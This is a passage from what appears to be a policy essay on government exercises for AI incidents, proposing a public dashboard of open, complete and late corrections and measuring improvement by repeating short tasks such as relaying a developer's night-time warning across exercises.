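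An observer could ask the same questions about AI exercises: when the next one will take place, which official is responsible for each correction, and how many corrections are overdue. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page, updated on 27 November 2026, already links to a dashboard on how the government is implementing the inquiry's recommendations. A similar page for AI exercises could show how many corrections were open, complete and late without revealing what they were.

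A department can mark a correction as complete when it has only written a new document, so the count of completed corrections should be checked against performance in the next exercise. Suppose officials take 90 minutes to pass a developer's night-time warning to the lead department in the first exercise, then publish a new contact list and close the action. If the same call takes 85 minutes the next time, the correction has barely worked, but a drop to 15 minutes would be a real improvement.

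That comparison is fair only if the task stays the same, which conflicts with the advice to vary the scenario. Planners could do both by repeating a few short tasks in every exercise, such as the night-time call and the order to isolate a machine, while changing the rest of the scenario. After three or four exercises they would have a record of their own performance.
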